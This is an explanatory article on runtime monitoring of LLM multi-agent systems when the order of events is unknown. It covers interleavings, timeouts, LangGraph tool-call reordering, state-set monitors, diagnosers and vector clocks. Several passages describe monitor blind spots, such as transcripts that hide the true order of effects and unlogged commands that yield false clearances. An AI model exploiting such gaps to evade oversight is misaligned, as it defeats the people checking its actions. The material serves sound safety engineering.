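# Monitoring multi-agent systems when the order of events is unknown

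## Monitors, events and why their order is often unknown

Runtime verification, a branch of computer science, involves checking a program while it runs rather than proving in advance that it can never misbehave. An engineer attaches a second program, the monitor, which reads what the first one does and compares it with a written rule. Researchers have applied the method to computer chips, medical devices and ordinary software, and more recently to systems built on large language models (LLMs). In these systems, a model can write text and also call tools, which are functions that read files, query a database, send an e-mail or delete records. A surrounding program, the runtime, carries out the calls and returns the results to the model. A model equipped in this way is called an agent, and a multi-agent system has several agents working on shared files and databases, often at the same time.

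A monitor normally checks a rule against a single list of events, from first to last. When several agents are active at once, the order of that list may be little better than a guess, because several orders can fit everything the monitor has received. The rule may hold under one order and fail under another.

### Events, traces and policies

Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues (2018), in *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, use "event" for any kind of observation about a system. For agents, it helps to define an event more narrowly, as one observable step of an agent or a tool, such as a call, a result, or a message sent or received. What counts as one step is still partly a matter of choice. A deletion that takes four seconds can count as one event or as two, its start and its end. The choice matters when two operations overlap in time.

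A trace is a sequence of events in a total order, so for any two events, one comes first. A safety policy is a rule whose breach an observer can recognise after finitely many events, and no later event can undo the breach. An example is "Never delete data while there is no backup". The rule "Every backup job must end eventually" is not a safety policy, because a job that is still running may end later, so no finite trace breaks the rule.

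The monitor is a program that reads events while a system runs and issues a verdict on whether a policy is kept. Bartocci and colleagues describe verdicts as normally definite, meaning that the monitor does not change a verdict once it has issued it. That makes sense only if events reach the monitor in the order in which they happened. Instrumentation, the code that records events and passes them on, usually guarantees this, but Bartocci and colleagues name distributed systems as an exception. There the instrumentation can reliably report only a partial order, which shows which event came first for only some pairs of events. Taleb, Hallé and Khoury (2023) surveyed methods for handling imperfect traces in *Uncertainty in runtime verification* and noted that most work in the field still assumes complete, error-free traces.

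Many monitors are state machines. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, and each event either moves it to another state or leaves it where it is. A policy automaton is a state machine whose states record just enough of the past to check the policy. One of its states means that the policy has already been broken, and no event leads out of that state.

### Two agents and a backup

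Suppose two agents manage a company's data. Agent 1 checks that a backup exists (event c) and then deletes old data (d). Agent 2 starts a backup rotation (r), which replaces old backups with new ones, and then ends it (e). During the rotation, the old backup may already be gone and the new one incomplete. The policy therefore forbids deletions between r and e.

The automaton for this policy has three states: idle, rotating and violated. It starts in idle. Event r takes it from idle to rotating, e takes it from rotating back to idle, and d takes it from rotating to violated. Every other event leaves the state unchanged.

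An interleaving is a total order of all agents' events that keeps each agent's own order and fits everything else known about the order. Here c must come before d, and r before e. Nothing else constrains the four events, so an interleaving is determined by which two of the four positions agent 1's events take, and there are six interleavings.

| Interleaving | State after each event | Policy |
|---|---|---|
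| cdre | idle, idle, rotating, idle | kept |
| crde | idle, rotating, violated, violated | broken |
| cred | idle, rotating, idle, idle | kept |
| rcde | rotating, rotating, violated, violated | broken |
| rced | rotating, rotating, idle, idle | kept |
| recd | rotating, idle, idle, idle | kept |

Only crde and rcde break the policy. The position of c doesn't affect the result because the automaton ignores c. The policy permits cred, in which agent 1 checks a backup, agent 2 replaces it, and agent 1 then deletes data, relying on its check even though the backup it checked may no longer exist. A clean result doesn't rule out this sequence, so an engineer who wants to forbid it has to write a second rule.

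A monitor may receive all four events but have no information about how the two agents' steps fit together. *Runtime Verification of Traces under Recording Uncertainty*, by Wang, Ayoub and colleagues, addresses a version of this problem in which a recorder, similar to an aircraft's black box, stores observed values without the precise times at which they occurred. On a poster about the same work, Wang and colleagues define the verdict as true if every interleaving satisfies the property, false if none does, and undecided otherwise. By that rule the backup example is undecided. The table doesn't imply a one-in-three chance of a breach, because nothing so far makes the six orders equally likely.

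### Four ways to lose the order

Parallel tool calls are the most direct cause of unknown order. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual agent as a loop in which the model reads, thinks, replies or calls a tool, and begins again. A single loop that waits for each tool to finish produces its events one at a time. Many current systems work differently, and the paper lists function calls that run while the model keeps thinking, sub-agents that work on parts of a task in parallel, and coding tools that accept new instructions from the user mid-run. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that combine many tools, counts race conditions among the core bottlenecks for stability once long chains of calls change shared state and some of the calls run in parallel. A race condition is a fault,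 such as the forbidden deletion in the backup example, that occurs only when two operations happen in a particular order.

Reordering in transit is an older problem. A monitor often runs on a different machine from the agents and learns of events through a network. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2019), in *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams*, design their monitors for channels that can delay, reorder or lose messages. An earlier paper, *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (2017), attributes such faults to crashing components and uneven delays, and treats them as inherent to distributed systems. If the true order was rcde, a breach, and agent 2's connection is slow, the monitor may receive cdre. An automaton that processes events as they arrive then ends in idle and reports a clean run. The monitor can also raise a false alarm. If the true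 order was cdre and the report of d is late, the events may arrive as crde. If each agent numbers its own reports, the monitor can restore the order of each agent's events, but it still can't tell how agent 1's events fall among agent 2's.

Timestamps give the true order if all clocks agree, but they can give a wrong one if the clocks differ. Suppose agent 1's log has c at 12:00:01 and d at 12:00:07, while agent 2's log has r at 12:00:03 and e at 12:00:06. Merging the two files by time gives cred, which is clean. But if agent 1's clock runs two seconds fast, the deletion happened at 12:00:05, in the middle of the rotation, and the true order was crde. The merged file looks exactly like a reliable trace. Bounds on how far the clocks can differ would rule out some orders, and so would the causal order, which follows the messages that agents send one another.

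The remaining source is a call that times out after it has taken effect. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) models a tool call as an action, a response, and the state of the world before and after. It calls a tool atomic if the response accurately reflects the change in state. Real tools often aren't atomic. For example, a server may carry out an agent's deletion request, but the connection times out before the confirmation arrives, so the agent receives an error for a deletion that succeeded. The paper distinguishes the response channel, through which the agent learns what happened, from the effect channel, through which the action changes the world.

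Checking the database later only partly solves the problem. Some databases return stale data for a while after a write, so the checking routine that Mansoor and colleagues propose can return "unknown" as well as "true" or "false". Even "true" shows only that the deletion happened at some point between the request and the check. If agent 2 began or ended a rotation in that window, the order of d relative to r and e remains unknown. Mansoor and colleagues injected these faults into a simulated environment, so their experiments don't measure how often such timeouts occur in live systems.

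### Issued, carried out, logged

The "order" of a set of tool calls can mean the order in which the agents issue them, the order in which they take effect, or the order in which the log lists them. All three are the same in a program that waits for each step to finish before starting the next, but they can differ when calls are concurrent. For example, agent 1 may issue its deletion before agent 2 issues the rotation, but the rotation may begin first because the deletion waits in a queue. The log may list the two calls in the order their confirmations arrived.

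The backup policy concerns effects, because a deletion during a rotation puts the data at risk regardless of which the agents requested first. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, uses this distinction between requests and effects to formally define tool-effect reordering. Each operation has an issuance order, the sequence in which the agent meant its effects to happen, and a commit order, the sequence in which the runtime released them. Tool-effect reordering occurs when an operation has at least two effects and its commit order contains the same effects as its issuance order in a different sequence. Khan stresses that the usual database remedy of rolling back a bad transaction is often unavailable here, because a sent e-mail or an authorised payment cannot be undone.

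A log is more useful for ordering effects if it records when each call started and ended. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime that checks each proposed tool call against a set of permissions before running it. For every call that runs, its trace should contain a permission decision, then a start event, then a terminal event that marks completion or failure. The effect normally happens between the start and terminal events. If the deletion ended before the rotation started, the monitor can conclude that the deletion came first. If the two calls overlap, the log doesn't show which effect came first. A log with a single line per call doesn't record these intervals at all. After a timeout, the effect may fall outside the recorded interval, since the server may carry out the deletion after the runtime has recorded a failure.

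### Reordered effects in LangGraph

Khan also tested whether issue order and effect order differ in software that people use. The test was on ToolNode, a component of LangGraph, an open-source framework for building agents. ToolNode executes the tool calls a model emits in one turn. It starts them concurrently, and each takes effect when it finishes. According to Khan, the framework has no setting to preserve the issue order, and at least one user of the JavaScript version had asked for one without success.

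The experiment used version 1.2.5 of the software and five tools that make sense only in sequence: create a database, run migrations (updates to its structure), load reference data, build a search index, and switch on live traffic. The prompt described the task and the tools but didn't ask for anything to run in parallel. Khan gave it to three models, recorded whether each made several calls in one turn ("batched" them), and compared the order of the effects with the order of the calls.

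| Model | Turns with batched calls | Turns with reordered effects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 of 30 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 of 30 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | none | none |

Claude Haiku 4.5 issued one call per turn in all 60 turns, under two prompts, so its effects never came out of order. GPT-4o-mini always batched its calls. In 18 turns it issued the whole five-step sequence at once, and the effects came out of order every time. In the other 12 it issued two calls at once, and the effects came out of order in 4. In some runs the test program sent live traffic to a database that did not exist yet.

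Two controls support Khan's account of the cause. When all five tools took equally long, no reordering occurred. When they took different lengths of time, their effects occurred in order of delay, shortest first, in every run. Khan then replaced ToolNode's executor with one that waits for each call to finish before starting the next. This gave up the parallelism, but none of the 33 batched turns were reordered, compared with 24 before.

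The most awkward finding for monitoring is that the transcript doesn't show the order in which calls finished. In all 33 batched turns, ToolNode returned results to the model in the order of the calls, because the function that collects them sorts by position in the request, not completion time. A monitor that reads the conversation, as many monitors for LLM agents do, would therefore receive the five steps in a total order, but it would be the wrong order for a policy about effects, and nothing in the text would indicate this.

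The result needs some caution because the study is a single-author preprint covering one framework and three models, none of them at today's frontier. The executor and the order of the calls were real, but the tools were stand-ins that waited for a set time, so GPT-4o-mini's rate of 22 in 30 depends on those delays and on how often that model batches calls. Khan presents the finding as proof that the defect exists and an explanation of its mechanism, without claiming to show how common it is, which seems right. The mechanism is simple enough that the defect is likely wherever a runtime starts order-dependent calls together and doesn't control the order in which they finish.

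Another of Khan's measurements suggests that how often a fault occurs depends a good deal on the system's design. Khan tested a detector for a related fault, in which an agent acts on a value that another agent has overwritten since the first agent read it. The detector found no cases in 600 traces from a public collection of multi-agent runs, but few of those traces had agents reading and then writing shared state in the relevant way. In a test scenario built around a shared workspace, it found the fault in 90 of 100 sessions.

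Concurrent batches can increase the number of interleavings a monitor must consider. The six orders in the backup example assume that agent 1's deletion takes effect after its check. That assumption fails if agent 1 emits both calls in one turn and the runtime starts them together. The monitor then has to treat c and d as if they came from separate agents. The only fixed order is then r before e, which leaves twelve possible orders, four of which break the policy.

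### Random output and missing events

Language models also make it uncertain which events will occur, which is easy to confuse with unknown order. The same prompt can lead to different calls, so agent 1 may check the backup today and skip the check tomorrow. Unknown order concerns events that have already occurred, and it would remain even if every model always gave the same answer to the same prompt. Khan's formal model treats a language model's output as fixed by its input, which is unrealistic for most deployments, but the detectors work on recorded histories and do not depend on this assumption. The ToolNode test contains both kinds of uncertainty. GPT-4o-mini could batch two calls or five, and the order of their effects then depended on how long each tool took.

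Missing events are a separate problem because they change which events the monitor has to order. If the log has lost d, the monitor has only c, r and e. None of their possible orders is a violation, so the monitor cannot detect the breach. If the log has lost e, a harmless run of the form cred looks like crd, and the automaton reports a violation. Methods for handling gaps therefore need other information. *Runtime Verification for Timed Event Streams with Partial Information*, for instance, assumes that the monitor can tell when a gap began and when the trace became reliable again. A monitor may also receive every event in the right order but be unable to tell some of them apart, for example if the log records both r and e as "backup job changed status". *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) deals with that case and contrasts it with uncertainty about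 interleaving.

The categories overlap, and the timed-out deletion belongs to two of them. Until someone confirms that the deletion took effect, the monitor must allow for d never having happened, which adds cre, rce and rec to the original six interleavings. If the agent retries the request after the error, the monitor may also have to place a second d in the order.

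## Nondeterministic models and the set of possible states

The automaton for the backup policy is deterministic, so each state and event lead to exactly one next state. This makes it poorly suited to a call that times out, because the same error can leave the database in either of two conditions. A nondeterministic automaton can represent both, since the same state and event may lead to several next states. The idea dates from 1959, when Rabin and Scott described machines with several possible actions at each stage in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*.

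A monitor with a nondeterministic model can avoid guessing the next state by keeping a state set, which contains every state the system may be in given what the monitor has observed. It removes states from the set as later events rule them out.

### The update rule

A nondeterministic automaton has a finite set of states, one or more starting states and a table of transitions. For each state q and event x, the table lists the set δ(q, x) of possible next states. If δ(q, x) is empty, x cannot happen in q. The model may also contain unobserved steps, such as a server writing to its own disk, which change the state without producing an event that reaches the monitor.

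When x arrives, the monitor collects the successors under x of every state in its current set S. It then adds every state that the system could reach from those successors through any number of unobserved steps. In symbols, the new set is

S′ = U( ⋃ δ(q, x) over all q in S ),

where U(X) is X together with everything reachable from X by unobserved steps. The first state set is U applied to the starting states. A state in which x cannot happen adds nothing to the union, so it drops out.

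### A write that may have taken effect

Suppose the policy is "Never delete data while there is no backup", and agent 1 makes its own backup before it deletes old data. It asks a server to store the backup and waits for a reply or a timeout before doing anything else. It can also check whether the backup is there, and the check returns "found" or "missing". Four states are enough to describe the backup.

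| State | Meaning | Possible steps |
|---|---|---|
| absent | no backup, no open request | request → pending; missing → absent; delete → absent |
| pending | request sent, backup not yet written | unobserved write → written; timeout → absent |
| written | backup written, no reply yet | confirmation → stored; timeout → stored |
| stored | backup exists, no open request | request → written; found → stored; delete → stored |

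Each state also has a label, "kept" or "broken". The label starts as "kept", changes to "broken" if the agent deletes data in the state "absent", and never changes back.

The state set starts as {absent}. A request leads to pending, and the unobserved write adds written, so the set becomes {pending, written}. When the call times out, pending changes back to absent and written changes to stored, which gives {absent, stored}. If the agent then deletes the old data, the set contains absent, labeled broken, and stored, labeled kept.

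The agent could have done better by checking first. A result of "found" would have left stored as the only possible state, and "missing" would have left only absent. Retrying would also have worked if the server had confirmed the second request, because a confirmation can occur only in the written state and leads to stored.

A check after the deletion still narrows the set of possible states. "Found" leaves only the state stored, labeled "kept", and "missing" leaves only absent, labeled "broken". This works because each state in the model records both the condition of the backup and the label. The three-state automaton for the rotation policy puts all broken runs into one state, violated, which is compatible with any later event. A monitor that did the same here could never use a later check to rule out a violation.

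The same update rule handles unknown order. In the rotation example, suppose the monitor receives agent 1's check c and deletion d as they happen, but agent 2's log arrives only at the end. The monitor can treat the start and end of the rotation, r and e, as unobserved steps. When d arrives, agent 2 may not have started, may be rotating or may have finished, and d breaks the policy only if agent 2 is rotating. Once the log shows that the rotation has ended, two possible states remain. Agent 2 has finished in both, but the policy was kept in one and broken in the other. The six interleavings lead to only two labelled states because the set contains the states a run may have reached, without the order of events that led to them.

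### From state sets to observers and diagnosers

Rabin and Scott showed that every nondeterministic automaton has an equivalent deterministic one. Their proof uses what is now called the subset construction. Each state of the new automaton is a set of states of the original, and the update rule gives the transitions. In the timeout example, {pending, written} becomes a single state, and the event timeout leads from it to {absent, stored}.

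A nondeterministic automaton accepts a sequence if at least one of its runs ends in an accepting state. A monitor must also check whether every run does.

Control engineers use the construction for discrete-event systems, whose state changes only when an event occurs. *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (Yin, 2019) treats state estimation as a basic problem for anyone who must make decisions with incomplete information. An observer is the deterministic machine that tracks the possible states. A diagnoser is an observer whose states also show whether a failure may have occurred.

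Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues (1996), in *Failure Diagnosis Using Discrete-Event Models*, built diagnosers for heating and ventilation systems. They model each component separately, with normal and failed states, treat failures as unobserved events, and then combine the component models. An event that two components share changes the state of both at once, and any other event changes only the component it belongs to. In a small example, a valve can be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed, and a pump can be on, off, failed on or failed off, so even these two components have sixteen combinations of states.

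The sensors in that example measure pressure at the pump and flow through the valve. While the pump is off, they show no pressure and no flow whatever the valve is doing, so they cannot reveal a stuck valve. If the controller has opened the valve and started the pump, and the sensors show pressure but no flow, the only possible states are those in which the valve is stuck closed. The diagnoser thus infers the failure without observing it.

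In lecture notes from Çankaya University, Schmidt builds a diagnoser by attaching a fault label to each state of the system model and then computing the observer of the labeled model. The "kept" and "broken" labels in the timeout example serve the same purpose, but they track policy breaches instead of mechanical faults.

Engineers can also use a diagnoser before the system runs, to find out whether its logs will be enough to detect failures. Sampath and colleagues call a system diagnosable, roughly, if the diagnoser can detect every failure of the relevant kind after a finite delay. The system in the timeout example is not diagnosable. Suppose that, after a timeout and an unchecked deletion, the agent makes another request and the server confirms it. The state is now stored in both possible histories, but the label is kept in one and broken in the other. From then on the two histories allow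 exactly the same events, so no later event can show which one occurred. If the agent always checked between a timeout and a deletion, this ambiguity would not arise, provided the model is right about what a check shows.

Using the diagnoser to test whether breaches are detectable takes exponential time in the worst case, but Schmidt points to polynomial-time tests published in 2001 and 2002. These tests don't require building the full diagnoser.

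### Exponential tables and small sets

A model with n states has 2ⁿ subsets of states, and the subset construction may need nearly all of them. According to a reference page by EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, this sometimes makes the construction impractical for large automata.

The language "the k-th event from the end was a" shows how bad the growth can be. A nondeterministic automaton recognises it with k + 1 states, numbered 0 to k. It starts in state 0, where every event leads back to 0. An a may also lead from 0 to 1, which amounts to guessing that this a is the k-th event from the end. Each later event then moves the automaton to the next state, up to state k, which is accepting and has no outgoing transitions.

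For k = 3, the events a, b, b produce the sets {0, 1}, {0, 2} and {0, 3}. State 3 is in the last set, so the third event from the end was a. More generally, for i from 1 to k, state i is in the set exactly when the i-th event from the end was a.

A deterministic automaton for this language needs at least 2ᵏ states. Suppose two sequences of k events, each event being a or b, differ at position j. If both continue with the same j − 1 events, position j becomes the k-th from the end, so the automaton must accept one sequence and reject the other. It must therefore have been in different states after the original k events. Each of the 2ᵏ possible sequences thus needs its own state. At k = 20, the nondeterministic automaton has 21 states and the deterministic one has 1,048,576.

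A monitor can avoid storing the large table by computing each set only when it is needed. It keeps one bit for each state of the model to record whether that state is in the current set, and applies the update rule when the next event arrives. For k = 20 that takes 21 bits. The set never holds more than the model's n states, however long the run lasts. The exponential figure is the number of different sets that could arise across all possible runs, but the monitor needs only one of them at a time. Schmidt describes on-line diagnosis in the same way: the program constructs each diagnoser state only after observing an event.

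Updating the set after each event uses less memory than a finished table but takes more time. The table needs one lookup per event, while a set update may have to go through every transition for that event, and there can be as many as n² of them. A monitor can reduce this work by storing the sets it has already computed. Neither approach helps if n is very large, as it can be when each state of the model combines the states of many agents.

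### Three verdicts

The monitor derives its verdict from the labels in the state set, using the rule that Wang and colleagues apply to interleavings. The verdict is "kept" if every state is labelled "kept", "broken" if none is, and "undecided" otherwise.

A verdict of "kept" justifies the claim that no breach has happened so far in this run. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2022) stresses that good behaviour in one execution doesn't show that the system satisfies a property, since a future execution may violate it. "Kept" doesn't justify the agent's next action either. Right after the timeout, the set is {absent, stored} and the verdict is "kept", but a deletion would change the verdict to "undecided". A monitor that approves tool calls in advance therefore has to apply the update rule to the proposed call and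 judge the resulting set.

The monitor is justified in reporting a breach when the verdict is "broken", even if it still can't determine which state the system is in. This verdict is permanent because the label never changes back.

An "undecided" verdict is not grounds for either accusing the agent or clearing it. It may later become a definite verdict, as it does when the agent checks the backup after deleting. Like the table of interleavings, a plain set of states does not include probabilities.

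Much of the literature uses three verdicts in a different sense. Catta, Ferrando and Malvone's *Runtime Verification with Rational Multi-Monitors* gives the standard definition, in which a monitor returns "true" if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the property, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "?" otherwise. Under the backup policy, a clean and fully known trace gets "?" because the agent might still delete data without a backup later. This "?" expresses uncertainty about the future, whereas "undecided" expresses uncertainty about what has already happened. If a system reports both as "inconclusive", its users can't distinguish a possible breach from an ordinary run.

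Catta and colleagues also show that a monitor can report a false violation if it treats events it cannot observe as if they had not occurred. In their smart-home example, a rule requires the machine to make coffee once the residents are awake and in the bathroom. The monitor can observe the residents but not the coffee machine. The machine makes coffee, but the standard monitor detects no coffee event and reports a violation. Their revised monitor, which has six verdicts, returns one that leaves open whether there was a violation or only missing information. The update rule avoids the same mistake by including the unobserved possibilities in the set.

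### Three meanings of "nondeterministic"

A system behaves nondeterministically if the same state and event can really lead to different outcomes. In *A Foundation for Runtime Monitoring*, Francalanza, Aceto and colleagues give the example of a server that usually acknowledges a request once but occasionally twice. Language models are another example because their output varies.

A monitor's model can be nondeterministic even if the system is not. The server in the timeout example might follow fixed rules, and the backup either exists or doesn't. The model has two possible states after a timeout because the monitor can't observe which one the system is in.

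Francalanza and colleagues call a monitor deterministic if it always gives the same outcome for the same observations. Their notation allows a monitor with two branches for the same event, one ending in acceptance and the other in rejection, so that the verdict depends on which branch the monitor takes. A monitor that picked one possible state at random after each timeout could also give different verdicts for the same observations. A monitor that tracks the whole set of possible states is deterministic, even if the system or the model is nondeterministic.

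Francalanza and colleagues also distinguish soundness, meaning that every violation a monitor reports is real, from completeness, meaning that it reports every violation. With a correct model, a state-set monitor is sound. It isn't complete in the timeout example, because its verdict on some real violations stays "undecided". No other monitor with the same information could report those violations and remain sound, because a run that keeps the policy produces the same events as a run that breaks it.

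### What observed traces can settle

Some questions about a nondeterministic system remain unanswered even after many complete traces. *If At First You Don't Succeed*, by Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb (Symposium on Logic in Computer Science, LICS, 2025), studies rules about what a system *could* do in a given state. Logicians call these branching-time properties because they concern several possible continuations, and a single run follows only one.

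The running example is a server that can receive queries, answer them, allocate memory and close connections. The rule "every interaction starts with a received query" is easy to monitor, since one trace that starts differently proves a violation. Proving a violation of the rule "a server that can receive a query cannot also close the connection" requires two traces from the same starting state, one beginning with a query and the other with a closure.

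No number of traces can show that a server breaks a third rule, which requires that after a query, a server that can answer must not also be able to allocate memory. One server breaks this rule because a query sometimes takes it to a state where it can do either. Another follows it because each query takes it either to a state where it can only answer or to one where it can only allocate. Both produce the traces query–answer and query–allocate, and Achilleos and colleagues show that the two servers' full sets of traces are identical. Any monitor that rejected the first server from its traces would also have to reject the second, which follows the rule.

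Knowing more about the system can resolve this. If a query always leads to the same state, or to equivalent states, the two traces together prove a violation. Achilleos and colleagues work out exactly which rules of this kind become monitorable over several runs when certain events are deterministic. They also prove lower bounds on the number of traces needed. The rule about answering and allocating needs at least two, but the system may have to run more than twice because a passive monitor can't make it produce the right traces.

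The timeout example has the same structure. Suppose that after a timeout, an agent able to retry must not also be able to delete. One log shows a timeout followed by a retry, and another shows a timeout followed by a deletion. These logs don't prove a breach, because the backup may have been absent after the first timeout and stored after the second. An agent that retried only when the backup was absent and deleted only when it was stored would follow the rule.

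Achilleos and colleagues also apply the method to actors, which are concurrent processes that communicate by sending messages. In one example, two traces are enough to prove a violation if the monitor observes which internal messages the actors exchanged. If it observes only that some hidden communication took place, the traces are not enough, because the monitor can't establish that they passed through equivalent states. This is a good reason to log messages between agents in multi-agent systems, even when the policy doesn't mention those messages.

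The backup policy is less demanding because it concerns what happens within one run. A single trace can prove a breach if it contains enough information to rule out every run in which the backup existed.

### What if the model is wrong?

Everything so far assumes that the model includes every behaviour the system can produce. Soundness then follows by induction. The real state is in the first set. If it is in the current set and the model contains the step the system takes, the update rule puts the next real state in the next set. The real state is therefore always in the set, so it is safe if every state in the set is safe, and unsafe if none is. The argument fails if the model is missing even one transition that the system can take.

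The timeout model has at least one such gap, because it does not allow for a server writing the backup after the timeout. Suppose a check returns "missing", which leaves {absent}, and the server then carries out the delayed request just before the agent deletes the old data. The monitor reports a breach even though the deletion was safe.

A gap can also make the monitor miss a violation. Suppose the server has confirmed the backup, so the set is {stored}, and another agent then removes the backup with a command that the runtime doesn't log. When agent 1 deletes the old data, the monitor's set is still {stored}, so it reports that the policy was kept.

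If the state set becomes empty, the model and the observations contradict each other. For example, if the set is {stored} and a check returns "missing", no state in the model fits. The database may have returned stale data, another agent may have removed the backup, or the log may be wrong, and the monitor can't determine which. The false clearance above never produces an empty set, so a set that stays non-empty is only weak evidence that the model is complete.

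A monitor needs a separate error verdict for an empty set of possible states. "Every state in the set is safe" and "no state in the set is safe" are both true of an empty set, so a monitor that didn't check for one would return kept or broken depending on which condition it tested first. It also couldn't recover by reading more events, since an empty set has no successors. Someone has to inspect the system, or the monitor has to restart from a set large enough to contain the real state.

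An engineer can repair the model by adding the missing behaviour. Sampath and colleagues handle faulty sensors by treating each sensor as another component with normal and failed states, and an unreliable database check could be modelled in the same way. Late writes require a new state, late, in which the call has timed out but the server may still write the backup. The set of possible states after a timeout is then {absent, late, stored}. A check that returns "found" still reduces it to {stored}. After a check that returns "missing", the server may still write the backup, so the monitor avoids the false alarm but can no longer use that check to prove a breach.

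It is safer for a model to include behaviours that never occur than to omit behaviours that do. Extra behaviours can only enlarge the set of possible states. If all states in the larger set are safe, or none are, the same holds for the smaller set that an exact model would give. Definite verdicts therefore stay correct, but there are fewer of them. If a model allows any event to lead from any state to any other, its set contains every state after the first event, and the verdict is always undecided. The set is also never empty, so the model can't be used to detect a corrupted log.

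Completeness is hard to achieve for systems built on language models. Achilleos and colleagues mention systems governed by machine learning as an example of systems too poorly understood to model. Learning the model from past logs doesn't solve the problem. They point out that a model built from several runs, as in earlier work, may violate properties that the real system satisfies. Logs also contain only what has happened so far, so a model of LangGraph's ToolNode based on runs in which all tools took equally long would have missed the reordering that Khan found once their durations differed.

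A useful model has separate parts for the agent and its tools. The agent's part can allow any call at any time, so that it makes no assumption about what the language model will do. This adds few possible states as long as the runtime logs every call, because the monitor can identify the transition the agent took from each logged call. The restrictions can then come from the tools and the runtime, whose behaviour engineers can specify and test. Some actions leave no event, such as a shell command that changes files directly. The model must include every such action as an unobserved step that could happen at any moment, which enlarges the state set.

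## Causal order and the global states consistent with it

Messages between agents can rule out many of the orders a monitor would otherwise have to consider. Suppose agent 2 tells agent 1 that the backup rotation has ended, and agent 1 deletes the old data only after receiving this message. The rotation then ended before the deletion, whatever the agents' clocks show and however the log lists the two events. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) bases a general definition of order on this kind of evidence. Computer scientists later used this definition to work out every state a distributed system could have passed through.

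### Lamport's causal order

Lamport called his relation "happened before", and it is also known as the causal order. Written x → y, it is the smallest relation that meets three conditions:

1. If x and y are events of the same agent and x comes first, then x → y.
2. If x is the sending of a message and y is the receipt of the same message, then x → y.
3. If x → y and y → z, then x → z.

Two events x and y are concurrent if neither x → y nor y → x. One may have happened an hour before the other, but no one can tell from the agents' own steps and messages which came first.

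The relation x → y means that x could have affected y. Babaoğlu and Marzullo (1993) stress in *Consistent Global States of Distributed Systems* that x need not have done so. Even if Agent 1 ignored the message about the rotation, the order of the events would be the same.

The backup policy concerns effects, so the message proves which effect came first only if Agent 2 sends it after the rotation has ended and Agent 1 receives it before issuing the deletion. The rotation may end some time after Agent 2 requests it.

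### Vector clocks

Lamport gave each process a counter. A process raises its counter between events and attaches the value to every message it sends. When it receives a message, it makes sure its counter is higher than the attached value. If x → y, then x gets a lower number than y. The converse doesn't hold, so these numbers can't show whether two events are concurrent.

In the backup example without the message, c and r both get the number 1, and d and e both get 2. Lamport breaks ties with a fixed ranking of the processes. If agent 1 ranks first, the order is crde, which breaks the policy, but if agent 2 ranks first, it is rced, which keeps the policy. An order that breaks the policy is therefore not evidence of a breach. Lamport wanted a total order so that processes could agree on matters such as who may use a shared resource next, and any total order that respects → serves that purpose.

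A vector clock keeps the information that a single counter loses. Each agent i has a list V with one counter for every agent in the system, all starting at zero, and updates it as follows:

- For an internal step or a sent message, it adds 1 to V[i]. A sent message carries a copy of the updated list.
- For a received message carrying the list T, it first replaces each V[k] with the larger of V[k] and T[k], and then adds 1 to V[i].

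The timestamp V(x) of an event x is the list just after the update. If x belongs to agent i, V(x)[i] is the position of x among agent i's events. Every other counter V(x)[k] is the number of agent k's events that causally precede x. For an event x of agent i and an event y of a different agent j, this gives a simple test:

x → y exactly when V(x)[i] ≤ V(y)[i].

For an event x of agent i and an event y of another agent j, V(x)[i] is x's position among agent i's events, and V(y)[i] is how many of those events precede y. If x is agent i's third event and at least three of those events precede y, x must be one of them. So x precedes y when V(x)[i] ≤ V(y)[i]. The two events are concurrent when neither precedes the other, which means that V(x)[i] > V(y)[i] and V(y)[j] > V(x)[j].

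Sends and receipts are events too, but a policy might not depend on them. *Detection of Global State Predicates* (Marzullo and Neiger, 1991) therefore uses a weaker clock that counts only relevant events, which are those that could change the condition the monitor is checking. Messages still carry the lists, and receivers still merge them, but sending or receiving a message doesn't increase an agent's own counter. The table shows both clocks for a run in which agent 2 reports the end of the rotation and agent 1 receives the message after its check but before its deletion.

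| Event | Agent | Clock counting all events | Clock counting only c, d, r and e |
|---|---|---|---|
| c: check backup | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| r: start rotation | 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| e: end rotation | 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| send message | 2 | (0, 3) | (0, 2) |
| receive message | 1 | (2, 3) | (1, 2) |
| d: delete data | 1 | (3, 3) | (2, 2) |

In the last column, the second counter is 2 for both e and d, so e → d. Events c and e are concurrent because c has the higher first counter and e has the higher second counter. Without the message, d would have the timestamp (2, 0) and would be concurrent with both r and e.

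Vector clocks also help a monitor whose reports arrive out of order. Under a rule that Babaoğlu and Marzullo call causal delivery, the monitor holds back a report of event x from agent i until it has processed exactly V(x)[i] − 1 events from that agent and at least V(x)[k] from every other agent k. If the report of d arrives with the timestamp (2, 2) when the monitor has processed only c and r, the monitor waits for the report of e, and it waits forever if that report is lost. The rule ensures that the monitor processes the events in an order in which they could have happened, although there may be many other such orders.

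### Consistent cuts and their lattice

A cut specifies how many of each agent's events have happened so far. In the backup example, the cut (2, 1) contains both of agent 1's events and the first of agent 2's. A cut is consistent if it contains every causal predecessor of its events. In terms of vector clocks, a cut is consistent if no event in it has a timestamp entry larger than the cut's number for the same agent.

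An inconsistent cut describes a state that the system could never have been in. Babaoğlu and Marzullo show how this can produce a false alarm in a system of three servers that send each other requests and wait for replies. A monitor asks each server which requests it has yet to answer, and the servers reply at different moments. Server 1 replies to the monitor and then sends a request to server 3, which includes that request in its own reply to the monitor. Together, the replies to the monitor show server 1 waiting for server 3, server 3 for server 2 and server 2 for server 1. The monitor reports a deadlock, but the three servers were never all waiting at once.

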